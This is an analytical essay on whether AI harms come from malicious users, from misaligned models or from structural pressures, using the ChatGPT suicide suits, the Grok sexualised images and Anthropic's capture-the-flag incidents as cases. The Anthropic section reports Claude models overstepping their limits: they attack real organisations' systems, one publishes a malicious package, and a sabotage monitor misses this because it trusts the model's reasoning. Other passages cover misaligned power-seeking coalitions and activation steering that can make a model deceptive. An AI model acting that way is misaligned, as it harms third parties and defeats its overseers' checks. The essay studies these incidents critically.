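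Nobody in this case had ill intent, so the harm cannot have depended on it. The user, Adam Raine, was the person who died, and breaking a company's terms is not the same as wishing someone harm. Requiring a parent's consent also does little to protect a 16-year-old if the company never checks whether a parent has given it.

It is much harder to know whether a better-behaved model would have saved him. He had been at risk for years and might have died even if he had never opened ChatGPT. He might also have lived if it had kept sending him to his parents or a doctor. The Raines point to a plausible fault in ChatGPT's instructions. They say that OpenAI's Model Spec required it to refuse requests about self-harm but also to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users what they meant. An instruction like that helps a model avoid treating honest people as criminals. But a suicidal teenager has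 no bad intentions to detect, so a model that checks only for malicious intent will not recognize that he is in danger.

Different incentives might also have helped, if the family is right that OpenAI valued time spent in the app over safety. That claim rests mainly on allegations and former employees' complaints, and no court has tested it yet.

OpenAI's lawyers blamed misuse in a court filing, but the company had begun repairing its product about two months earlier. It had been adding parental controls since September 2025, including alerts to parents when a child seems distressed.

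In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy joined the suit to eleven other cases in February 2026 and paused all of them until a new judge took over. OpenAI had supported this, and Matthew Raine had opposed it. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that in July lawyers for the families told the court that the number of suits could soon grow from about two dozen to 50 or more, and that the litigation could last for years. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman that summer approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side. In October the campaign group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits, which the group expects to join the others.

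### Misuse, defects and crimes in law

"Misuse" means something different in product law than in AI companies' safety work. In product law, a person misuses a product by using it in a way its maker did not intend, whether or not they mean any harm. For example, standing on a kitchen chair to change a light bulb is misuse.

A chair maker is not automatically free of responsibility when someone stands on one of its chairs and falls. If the maker should have expected people to do this, which lawyers call foreseeable misuse, it has to design for it or at least warn them. Under California's standard jury instructions, a company that wants to escape liability altogether must show that the misuse was so extraordinary that it could not reasonably have foreseen it, and that the misuse should therefore count as the only cause of the harm. When the misuse is less surprising, a jury can still find the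 user partly at fault and reduce the damages to match.

OpenAI will probably struggle to show that Adam Raine's use was unforeseeable in this sense. It had trained ChatGPT to direct people to suicide hotlines and ran a classifier that looked for self-harm, so it plainly expected some users to raise the subject. Using these safeguards as evidence against OpenAI should not discourage companies from building them, because the test is what a company should have foreseen, and suicidal users would be just as foreseeable to a company without safeguards. OpenAI's claim that Raine deliberately got around the safeguards is a better argument, because a jury could accept it and assign him a share of the fault even if it found ChatGPT defective.

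A design defect is a fault in a product's plan, so every copy has it. A plaintiff who claims strict liability must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. In California, a plaintiff can prove a design defect in two ways. The first is to show that the product was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. The Raines rely on this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The second is to show that the design's dangers outweigh its benefits, which usually depends on whether a safer design was practical. ChatGPT's refusals to reproduce copyrighted books help the family on the second test because they suggest that OpenAI knew how to make ChatGPT stop.

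The lawyers who asked for the cases to be joined listed several features they consider defective, including a memory that stores intimate details, a manner that imitates human empathy, and constant availability. Few of these are malfunctions. Many customers like a chatbot that remembers them, so a jury would have to weigh their pleasure and convenience against the danger to a minority. There is also a more basic dispute about whether product liability law, which developed for physical goods, covers a chatbot's words at all.

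The third doctrine concerns crimes. If a company's carelessness gives someone the opportunity to commit a crime, that crime may break the chain of responsibility between the company and the victim, but usually only if it was not reasonably foreseeable. A company whose locks open with any key cannot argue that a burglary broke the chain, because locks are supposed to prevent burglary. American courts have often held that suicide, as the dead person's own act, also breaks the chain, though the exceptions differ between states.

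OpenAI is making an argument of this kind about a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. A woman has sued the company on the grounds that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's reply that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. OpenAI's position is stronger here than in the Raine case, since the gunman was malicious and nobody disputes that he is to blame. The outcome may depend on what he told ChatGPT, because the shooting is much harder to call unforeseeable if he described his plans. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, the widow of a man killed in the attack says that ChatGPT helped to plan it and disputes that free speech protects OpenAI.

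Blame is harder to divide in the case of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A suit in state court concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, and another in federal court concerns whether it contributed to his suicide. The Daily Journal (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let the suicide suit go ahead without waiting for the other. If ChatGPT contributed to the killing, Soelberg's intent was partly a result of its behaviour, so the question of what would have happened without his ill intent is not really separate from the question of what a better model would have done. OpenAI also can't defend itself against his mother's claim by arguing that the victim misused ChatGPT, because she was not the one using it in those conversations.

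These doctrines can divide responsibility between several parties, as when the jury in the Los Angeles trial over addictive design assigned 70% to Meta. They are therefore more flexible than the argument behind bad-actor framing, in which the search for who is responsible stops once a culprit is found. But a court works backwards from one injury, and an award of damages doesn't specify what an engineer should change.

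State governments have sued on grounds that mostly don't depend on the user's conduct. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly alleging that it made unfounded claims about the safety of its products. Florida had brought a similar suit in June. The states' examples of harm range from encouraging suicide to poor tax advice. Whether a product is as safe as the company promised depends on the product, so it makes little difference whether the person harmed had broken the terms of use.

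### The Grok images

In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X found that Grok, which like X belongs to Elon Musk's xAI, would readily edit photos to undress people. X had just added a button that let anyone alter a picture in someone else's post without the poster's permission. Users told Grok to put women in bikinis or transparent clothing, and some did the same with pictures of children. Grok posted many of the results publicly under the original photographs.

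The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The images alone cannot show how many of the adults had agreed to be depicted this way, but even if most had, a very large number would not have.

Musk first responded by warning users on 3 January 2026 that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. X promised to suspend accounts permanently and work with the police. Musk later said that Grok only makes images when users ask for them, and attributed any unexpected results to people hacking its prompts. This is closer to bad-actor framing than any of the planned documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, because Musk did not fault the tool.

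Regulators focused more on what the company had built. On 12 January, Ofcom, Britain's internet regulator, opened an investigation into, among other things, whether X had assessed the risk to British users before changing its service and whether it had taken proper steps to keep them from seeing illegal images. Two weeks later, the European Commission opened its own into whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features. California's attorney general also began an inquiry, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok.

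On 9 January X limited image generation through Grok's account on the platform to paying subscribers. This would make offenders easier to trace, but the British government called it insulting to victims because it turned the ability to make unlawful images into a premium service. On 14 January X announced that it had stopped the account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for all users, including subscribers. It also said it would block such images in places where they are illegal. Reuters reporters later tried Grok with photographs of themselves and their colleagues and found that it still often sexualised the people pictured, even when they warned it that those people had not consented.

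Most of this harm did depend on ill intent, or at least on a callous joke, since someone had to choose a photograph and ask. So Musk was right about the users, and prosecuting the worst of them is reasonable. But prosecution could never have worked as the main remedy. Three million images in eleven days is about 190 a minute, and no police force can investigate at that rate, whereas a single change to the product applies to every request at once.

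A model that refused requests to undress women in photographs would have prevented most of the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about missing context is weak here, because the purpose of such a request is clear from its wording, and they accept a ban on nude images anyway.

Competitive pressure probably mattered too, though the evidence is less direct. xAI had advertised a "spicy" setting for its image generator since August 2025, when most of its larger rivals refused requests for sexual images. The editing button and public replies made the images easy to create and quick to spread. A company under less pressure to win users from larger competitors might have tested these features for longer. But other companies faced the same competition and did not release anything quite like this, so competition can't excuse xAI's choice.

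In this case, blaming users came before the repair but did not prevent it. The wider restriction followed only when several governments were already acting. A victim protected only by the threat of account suspensions would have had to wait until someone made the picture, then report it.

### Claude models on the open internet

Anthropic tests its models' hacking ability with "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden information. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three cases in which models had instead broken into the systems of real organisations, and it later found a fourth. An outside partner had built all the exercises. The models were told that there was no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had left one open, and the instructions didn't specify which systems they were allowed to attack.

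At first Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Its models had kept writing that the systems in front of them were simulated, and the company took this at face value. In September, Anthropic revised this account in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* and also blamed two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep working on a task even when this could do harm.

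The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in a public software library, where 15 outside systems installed it. Researchers reran the model from different points in the episode and changed what it could see. Clearer signs that the systems were real made it more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence left no doubt. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw individual pieces of the same evidence, without the episode's history, were much more likely to recognise a real system.

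Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An unreleased research model stopped as soon as it realised that the systems were real, but this may have been luck, since it carried on in most reruns.

The assessment is harsher than Anthropic's first account, which counts in its favour because the company has reasons to play down such incidents. But Anthropic is still judging its own product, and it acknowledges that some of the evidence is weak because a model's written reasoning does not always reveal what drives its behaviour. Anthropic found no sign that the models had pursued goals of their own or tried to hide what they had done, and it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. METR, an independent organisation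 that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate, with access to employees and to records from outside the period of the incidents.

No malicious user took part. The testers asked for an attack, but on a machine set up for that purpose. A better-behaved model would have prevented the harm by stopping when the signs pointed to real systems. Anthropic also believes that nothing would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as planned. In Reason's Swiss cheese model, harm occurs when several safeguards fail together, as the model's behavior and the network isolation did here.

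The open connection came from people setting up a test wrongly, and it does not fit neatly under any of the three questions. Neither ill intent nor the model caused it, and there is no evidence that commercial pressure did. Different incentives might have led someone to check the set-up more carefully, but one could say that about almost any mistake, so it does little to explain this one.

Anthropic's change of mind affected what it had to fix. If the only fault had been an open connection, it could have closed the connection and been stricter with partners. Once it concluded that the models had reasoned badly, it also had to ask why its tests hadn't revealed the problem beforehand. It had never run an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and couldn't be solved within the permitted systems. It has now added one. In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos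 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models still did so about 30% of the time.

Safeguards against misuse may also stop a model's own failures. The models had run without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products, as is normal in such tests. Anthropic found that the classifiers it uses to stop hackers from misusing Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. But a new monitor designed to catch sabotage and extreme recklessness by the model itself missed the worst of the three, the Mythos 5 incident, because it relied on the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated.

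### Should we drop the distinction?

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He made the proposal in a short talk, *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024), which he called a provocation. In his view, the distinction made sense while AI systems were tools that people operated step by step. As they become agents, a person will misuse one mainly by telling it to do something on its own, and what follows will look much the same as if the AI had started by itself. Only the first step differs, and Ngo doubted that it was the most important one.

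He argued that much of the technical work is also the same. Monitoring is one example, as it is in Google DeepMind's plans. Checking whether a model is waiting for the right moment to turn on its developer resembles checking whether someone has planted a hidden trigger in it. If one AI can send another a message that makes it do something bad, the message is in effect a jailbreak that no human wrote.

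Ngo thought that, for governments, the size of an actor matters more than whether it is human. States have built most of the worst biological weapons, though people usually discuss such weapons as something terrorists might make with an openly available model. A state will have powerful AI whether or not anyone publishes a model, so restricting open models might hinder terrorists but mainly weaken the defenders against a hostile state. He suggested talking instead about "misaligned coalitions", groups of people and AI systems that try to seize power illegitimately. It would often be unnecessary to know who was in charge of such a group.

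This works well for the spying campaign that Anthropic uncovered in 2025, where AI did most of the work and the victims needed the same protection whoever had given the order. It works less well for the three cases here. Neither Adam Raine nor ChatGPT was trying to seize power. The people who used Grok to humiliate women made one request at a time, so there was no long autonomous stage to obscure the first step. A court also has to know whether a person or the model took that step. If a hacker told Claude to attack a company, the police should look for the hacker, but if Claude misread an exercise, there is nobody to arrest and Anthropic has to retrain the model.

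Another reason to keep the distinction is that fixing one problem can worsen the other. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) makes this argument about artificial general intelligence, which it defines as future AI that surpasses people at virtually all intellectual work. Such a system might take control from humanity if it does not share its developers' goals, but if it faithfully does what people want, some of them could use it to dominate everyone else.

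They argue that many of the alignment techniques they examine plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Training on human ratings makes a model more helpful and honest, which also makes it more useful to someone who wants to make a weapon. Refusal training counters this, but people keep finding ways around it. Another technique adjusts a model's internal activity to make it, say, more honest, but reversing the adjustment makes it more deceptive. For now, that requires access to the model's inner workings, which the developer has, as does anyone who has stolen the model or downloaded an open one.

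Suppose, for illustration, that an AI agent does what its user intended in 80% of tasks, and better training raises this to 95%. Out of 1,000 honest tasks, the number that go wrong falls from 200 to 50. Out of 100 malicious tasks that get past the agent's refusals, the number that succeed rises from 80 to 95. The training is still worthwhile if the honest tasks are office work and the malicious ones are petty fraud. It may not be if one of the 15 extra malicious successes could be a biological weapon, unless the developer also improves the refusals. Counting failed honest tasks and successful malicious ones together as "AI doing harm" would hide this trade-off.

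Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung did not measure any of this. Their argument concerns systems that do not yet exist, and they describe their claims about particular techniques as tentative. Their definition of "misuse" also includes developers who build a system for their own malevolent ends, which Hoffmann's scheme would classify as harm by design. The distinction affects the remedy, because refusal training and account bans do not protect the public from the company that controls them.

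They do not think the trade-off is inevitable. A model could follow human goals closely enough to avoid a takeover without obeying every order. A developer could also try to align a system with the interests of everyone it might affect, so that its user's wishes would not automatically take priority. Grok was far from this, since it did what its users asked and the women in the photographs had no say.

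Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree with Ngo less than it first appears. To reduce misuse without giving up alignment, they recommend making models harder to trick, controlling what models can do even if they are misaligned, and above all good governance. Much of this is the shared work Ngo had in mind, and a company could reasonably give it to one team. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully is different, because a developer first needs to know whether it is more worried about the model or about the people who will give the instructions.

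## Harms that no single user or model causes

Structural harm can occur even when every user is honest and every model works as intended. A developer then has no account to close or fault to fix, and it is not obvious who should act. Examples include a shortage of jobs for beginners and the pressure to release models early.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

Many professions train their future experts by giving them simple work. A junior lawyer reads thousands of documents and gradually learns which ones matter. If AI does the reading, a law firm needs fewer juniors. In its agenda for research on AI's effects, Anthropic (2026) asks what happens if AI takes over the tasks that used to build expertise: "how do people become experts in the first place?"

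AI may already be reducing hiring. In interviews with Anthropic, people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but less hiring. Interviews with a company's own customers cannot show that AI caused the drop, but the pattern is plausible because leaving a post empty is easier than dismissing someone.

Suppose 100 law firms each hire ten trainees a year, and half of the trainees eventually become senior lawyers. The profession gains 500 senior lawyers a year. If AI leads each firm to hire only four trainees, that number falls to 200. Each firm's choice makes sense, because trainees are expensive and a rival can hire them away once they know the job. If one firm went back to hiring ten, the profession would gain only three more senior lawyers a year.

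Banning users would be pointless, since the law firms are honest customers using the product as its developer intended. Correcting the model's mistakes could make things worse, because a more accurate model can replace more trainees. The shortage of senior lawyers might never happen if AI learns to do their work too, or if cheaper legal services create enough new demand. Even then, the people who couldn't get a first job would have been harmed.

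### Pressure to release early

OpenAI gave its staff nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before launch, according to people who spoke to Fortune (2024). Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI was hurrying to launch before Google.

Competition can lead companies to rush even if they would all prefer to test for longer. Suppose two companies share a market worth 100 points. They split it equally if they both test thoroughly or both rush, but a company that rushes alone gets 70. A company that rushes also loses 10 points to repairs and lost reputation. The table gives one company's result for each combination.

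| | Its rival tests thoroughly | Its rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **It tests thoroughly** | 50 | 30 |
| **It rushes** | 60 | 40 |

Each company gains 10 points by rushing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore rush, so each ends up with 40 points instead of the 50 it would have had if neither had rushed, and the public gets two poorly tested models.

No user takes part in this decision, so banning users would not change it. Engineers can fix the faults people find after release, but the next model will get the same hurried tests. A new chief executive would face the same incentives. Changing those incentives would work better. If lawsuits or fines raised the penalty for rushing above 20 points, each company would do better by testing, whatever its rival did.

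Competition helps explain rushed releases but doesn't force them, because real companies have more freedom than the ones in this example. Some customers will pay for reliability, and Anthropic delayed its next model in November 2026 without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

### Google DeepMind's reasons for leaving these harms out

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan covers misuse and misalignment but not structural risks. Shah and colleagues explain that structural risks are a much bigger category and that each one often needs its own approach. Their examples include AI companions that distract people from real relationships, surveillance that helps dictators stay in power, and a society whose values stop changing because everyone asks the same AI assistant for moral advice.

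Shah and colleagues also argue that a developer is badly placed to help with structural risks, because many of them call for new norms or institutions. People may not agree on what would count as a solution. Some would welcome an AI companion for a lonely widower, while others would find it sad. Shah and colleagues think settling such questions may take a wider political discussion.

Their technical work could still be useful. For example, if developers learn to train models to meet loosely worded goals, a government could require a model not to encourage dependence. Allan Dafoe, who helped introduce the structural perspective in 2019, co-authored the paper, so the team knew the case for it.

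Shah and colleagues describe structural harms as slow enough that "in principle there is plenty of time to counteract" them. This fits badly with the rest of the paper, where they find it plausible that very powerful AI will arrive by 2030 and then speed up AI research, leaving "very little calendar time" to notice problems and react. On that timeline, a profession that needs ten years to discover a shortage of senior staff would respond far too late.

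The paper also warns of "a potential race to the bottom on safety" and calls for shared standards to prevent it. Such a race is itself a structural problem, and it could undermine the technical plan if it pressured a company into skipping some of the tests.

### What a developer controls

These are good reasons to leave structural risks out of a technical paper, but weaker reasons for a company to leave them out of its other plans. A developer sets its prices and release dates, decides whether to reward staff for keeping people in the app longer, and chooses what data to share. These decisions affect many of the harms on Shah and colleagues' list.

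A developer can't cure loneliness or reform legal training, but it can help with both. It can stop treating longer conversations with a companion chatbot as a success. It can also tell professional bodies which junior legal tasks its customers are handing to AI, years before a shortage of senior lawyers appears. It could charge less for a version that teaches trainees than for one that does their work, though many firms might still prefer the one that does the work.

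Kolt (2024) argues that organisations building AI have limited incentive to install adequate safeguards because they do not bear the costs of harms spread across society. Kolt thinks market forces are unlikely to solve the problem and proposes principles for regulators instead.

Another objection to companies taking charge of these harms is that nobody elected them to make the trade-offs involved. Anthropic's research agenda includes the question of whether AI companies, working with governments, could control how fast AI spreads through each part of the economy, much as central banks use interest rates to moderate inflation. If the companies slowed its spread in law to protect trainees, people who cannot afford a lawyer would wait longer for cheap legal help. Competitors that agree to hold back a product may also break competition law.

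That objection is persuasive when a company wants to decide how many junior lawyers a country should have. It is much weaker when applied to the company's own release dates and engagement targets, because the company has to set those anyway. Ignoring their effects on society does not make these decisions neutral. Sharing data is even easier to defend, because it leaves the decision to the public and better informs them.

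### Does "structural" mean that nobody is to blame?

AI researcher David Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objected to dividing existential risks from AI, such as human extinction, into accidents and misuse. He thinks most of the risk is structural, as with climate change. In his view, "accident" makes a disaster sound unpredictable when the people involved should have known better, while "misuse" suggests a villain who wanted it to happen. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, he wrote, but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. He thinks this division hides such negligence and the incentives that encourage it.

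Rohin Shah, who later became the first author of Google DeepMind's plan, disagreed about the wording. He pointed out that people call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was more likely than "accident" to suggest that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that avoiding "structural" would lead people to think developers only needed to be more careful, when incentives would keep pushing them to be less careful.

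Steven Byrnes noted that the official commission on the Three Mile Island "accident" still assigned plenty of blame. He also wanted to keep some way of describing a catastrophe that an AI system's makers did not intend, because newcomers often assume that any warning about AI must be about people using it to do harm. For them, talking about accidents can correct an excessive focus on bad actors. When someone suggested replacing "accident" with "recklessness", Rob Bensinger replied that researchers who did not feel reckless would conclude that they were not to blame.

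Google DeepMind's paper gives some support to Shah's worry about the word. A diagram in it describes structural risks as harms for which "no single agent is at fault", but the text defines them as harms that changing one person's behaviour or one system would not have prevented. A harm can meet the text's definition even when individual agents are at fault. Suppose ten factories poison a river, and the waste from any nine of them would kill the fish. No factory could save the fish by stopping alone, but all ten share the blame.

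The definition in the text is therefore better, because it correctly implies that fixing one factory is not enough, without excusing any of them. Likewise, a company that releases a poorly tested model is not excused because its rival would have done the same.

### Research teams inside the companies

AI companies have responded to structural harm mainly by studying it. The Verge's *It’s their job to keep AI from destroying everything* reports that nearly every major AI company has a team for direct harms such as scams and bioweapons. Anthropic also had a nine-person societal impacts team, with no direct equivalent at its big competitors. One of its members, Deep Ganguli, described his job as finding "inconvenient truths" about AI that technology companies have incentives not to publicise.

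Anthropic has since combined its societal impacts team with its economic researchers and its Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of what its models can do, to form the Anthropic Institute. The company did not say how many people work there. Its website lists 25 posts from the societal impacts team, 26 from the economists and 51 from the alignment team. Posts vary too much in size for these counts to measure spending, but Anthropic clearly has more than an occasional interest in societal and economic research.

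The Institute studies some questions that tests of a single model cannot answer, such as how a population's beliefs change when a large share of it consults the same few models. Anthropic has promised that the Institute will shape the company's own decisions. It says this may include sharing data it would otherwise keep, such as its Economic Index, which tracks how people use AI at work. It may also include changing how the company releases technology, for which it cites its analysis of cyber threats as an example.

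In these two examples, economic research leads to a publication, while research on attackers leads to a change in a release. Two examples are too few to establish a policy, and at least one hire suggests that economic research may affect Anthropic's products. Anthropic says it hired Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI, to connect its economics work to how it trains and develops models. A price or release date that Anthropic changed because of its economists' findings would be better evidence.

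Anthropic also funds outside research through its Economic Futures programme, which offers grants and free use of its models and brings researchers and policymakers together. When it launched the programme, Anthropic acknowledged that no single organisation, including an AI company, could answer the questions AI raises for the economy.

OpenAI's work in this area has been less settled. In October 2024 the company disbanded its AGI Readiness team, moved the staff to other teams and reassigned its economic research. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, left the company. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that he wanted more independence, more freedom to publish and more time for issues that affect the whole industry. He still considered OpenAI an exciting place for many kinds of work.

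Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI, left next, in September 2025, on less friendly terms. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. Wired's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* cites four people who said OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's possible harm to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures. OpenAI replied that it had hired a chief economist and expanded the scope of its economic research.

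The four people spoke anonymously, and their account does not show whether OpenAI rejected any particular study because of its findings. But the dispute shows a problem with making a developer responsible for structural harm. Wired reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, urged the company to act as a responsible leader and "take agency for outcomes". That sounds like what critics of AI companies have been asking for, but a company that takes responsibility for AI's effect on jobs also has a reason to prefer research that makes that effect look good. Someone independent should therefore measure a harm, even if the developer does much of the work to reduce it.

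### Looking beyond the model

In *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Deirdre Mulligan, Nik Marda and Victor Zhenyi Wang make a broader case for involving outsiders. They argue that AI risk management focuses too much on models and leaves too many decisions to the companies that build or use them. Drawing on earlier research into regulation, they say that these companies lack independence and represent few people beyond those with an economic stake in them.

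One alternative is to start with a harm and work backwards through all the people, institutions and machines that contribute to it. Its proponents compare the present approach to the response to Hurricane Katrina in New Orleans, where the broken levees led to a $14.5 billion flood control system. The levee failures contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths, but so did depleted public services and other crumbling infrastructure, which a new levee could not fix.

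Mulligan and her co-authors want policymakers to map the causes of each harm, bring in outside experts and pay for tests of AI in real use. Their example is sexual images that people make or share without consent. Model developers can block some of these images, payment companies can refuse to serve the websites that sell them, search engines can stop listing them, and the law can require websites to take them down. This approach would have suited the Grok case well, but it is less clear how to apply it to structural harm, because the example involves people who mean to do wrong.

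One of their recommendations, that organisations using AI assess the risks of their own use but not systemic risks, could miss structural harm. In the invented legal profession, each of the 100 firms could honestly report that its AI reads documents accurately and harms no client. The shortage of trainees would appear only if policymakers assessed the effects across the profession. MIT's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?* lists one method for doing this, societal impact assessments, which examine effects on employment and power.

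In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a non-profit research organisation, STABL, and called for a broad range of defences against AI's risks, of which alignment is only one. They consider the most neglected defence to be resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and adapt to what AI does. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not think aligning models or restricting access to them is enough.

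They also want to reform institutions, not just protect them from AI. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They would look for ways to make testing faster and more efficient instead of treating the delay as permanent. The same approach might help junior lawyers. The profession could train them by having them handle small cases under supervision instead of relying on document review. If every firm paid into a fund that covered the cost of training, a firm that trained more people than its rivals would no longer lose money by doing so.

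Kapoor and colleagues think that the pace of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. If they are right, there may be more time to deal with structural harms, as Shah and colleagues suggest. But slow organisations are also slow to reform, so some of that time may be wasted.

Their claim that resilience is the most neglected defence is plausible, but they assume it without comparing spending on different defences. They are also launching an organisation to work on resilience. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) also proposes a resilience agenda, for critical infrastructure in the United States, and warns that people are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks.

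Critical infrastructure at least has operators and regulators who can make backup plans. For junior jobs, governments and professional bodies are the most likely candidates to take charge, because they can change how a whole profession trains its members. To do this in time, they will need data on which tasks AI is taking over, and much of that data belongs to AI companies.

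## Does blaming malicious users steer investment?

Bad-actor framing can steer AI companies' investment only if three things are true:

1. Companies attribute harm mainly to malicious users.
2. That attribution decides what they fund.
3. The money would otherwise go to model failures and structural harms.

A company might fit one of these premises and not the others. It could blame criminals in every press release and still spend most of its safety budget on alignment. It could also spend heavily on catching fraudsters because fraud is expensive, without having any view about who causes harm in general.

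### Do companies mainly blame users?

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) give the bluntest support for the first premise in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They write that the risk focus in AI companies' occasional disclosures "centers almost exclusively on malicious use", while the companies ignore profit-driven uses that may do as much harm. But this is one sentence with four citations, and the researchers did not count disclosures to support it. One of the citations is to Anthropic's March 2025 report on malicious uses of Claude, which would focus on malicious use whatever the company's other disclosures covered.

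The companies' general statements fit that description badly. The study of 75 company documents found much discussion of flattery, bias and models that get around their safeguards. Amodei puts the responsibility on developers, writing that whether we lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can inspect its internal workings and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

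What a company says also depends on who will read it. In October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the prospectus plays down the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also concludes that, apart from letting in outside evaluators, Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. A month later, however, Anthropic delayed its next model.

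The first premise is false as a general account of how AI companies explain harm. Threat reports do concentrate on malicious users, however, and OpenAI blamed users directly in its court filing, as did Musk in his first response to the Grok images. It is still worth testing whether blaming a user for a particular harm affects what the company spends on addressing it.

### What company researchers publish

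If blaming malicious users steered research, company papers should lean towards stopping them. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written by authors at five companies and six American universities. They used a keyword search and then a language model to identify 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability, 383 from companies and 795 from universities. When a paper had authors at several institutions, they divided the credit by each institution's share of the authors.

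Company safety papers increasingly focused on alignment and on testing models before release. Alignment research is about how the model itself behaves, including whether it deceives people, so a company that thought only users were dangerous would have little reason to do it. Only four papers in the database dealt with moderation and filtering, which are among the main safeguards against malicious users.

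The researchers also searched titles and abstracts for words that suggest high-risk uses of AI products. They found 67 company papers, about 4% of the companies' output, and 217 university papers, about 6%.

| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including false statements and coding errors | 24 | 28 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 | 53 |
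| Audits, standards and other disclosure | 7 | 15 |
| Influence on users, including flattery and persuasion | 6 | 16 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 5 | 16 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 |

The row on misinformation, spam and phishing fits the hypothesis poorly. Across all subjects, the universities published about 2.3 papers for each company paper, but on these topics they published more than six. Phishing and disinformation are among the most common examples of malicious use, so companies that directed their research towards malicious users should have published a lot on these topics.

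The companies published almost as much on accuracy as the universities did, possibly because a chatbot that makes fewer things up is easier to sell.

The 4% is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, not just their safety papers. Strauss and colleagues also report how many of the papers on each subject count as safety research, but only for companies and universities combined. If the same proportions hold for companies alone, about 32 of their 255 safety papers (after the adjustment for authorship) dealt with these subjects. That is roughly one in eight, which is less alarming than 4%. Still, no paper from the companies or the universities covered addiction to chatbots or people forming relationships with them.

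An earlier count found a similar emphasis. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest groups were:

- **Human feedback (39%):** better ways to train models on people's judgements, especially when the work is hard for people to judge
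- **Interpretability (24%):** tools for working out what is going on inside a model
- **Robustness (13%):** keeping a model from failing on unusual inputs, including hostile ones
- **Safety evaluations (11%):** tests for dangerous abilities

Even if every paper on robustness and safety evaluations were about malicious users, along with the two on making models forget dangerous knowledge, that would be only 21 of the 80 papers, or 26%. The true share could be somewhat higher, because developers also use human feedback to teach models to refuse. But most of this research was about getting the model to behave well.

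Both counts are therefore evidence against the idea that companies neglect model failure, but they don't show that companies look after the people who use their products. Delaney and colleagues excluded research on systems already in use, so their figures can't show how much of it there was. Strauss and colleagues looked for it and found little. A company can make a model more honest in the laboratory without learning whether patients who ask it about their medicines end up taking the wrong dose.

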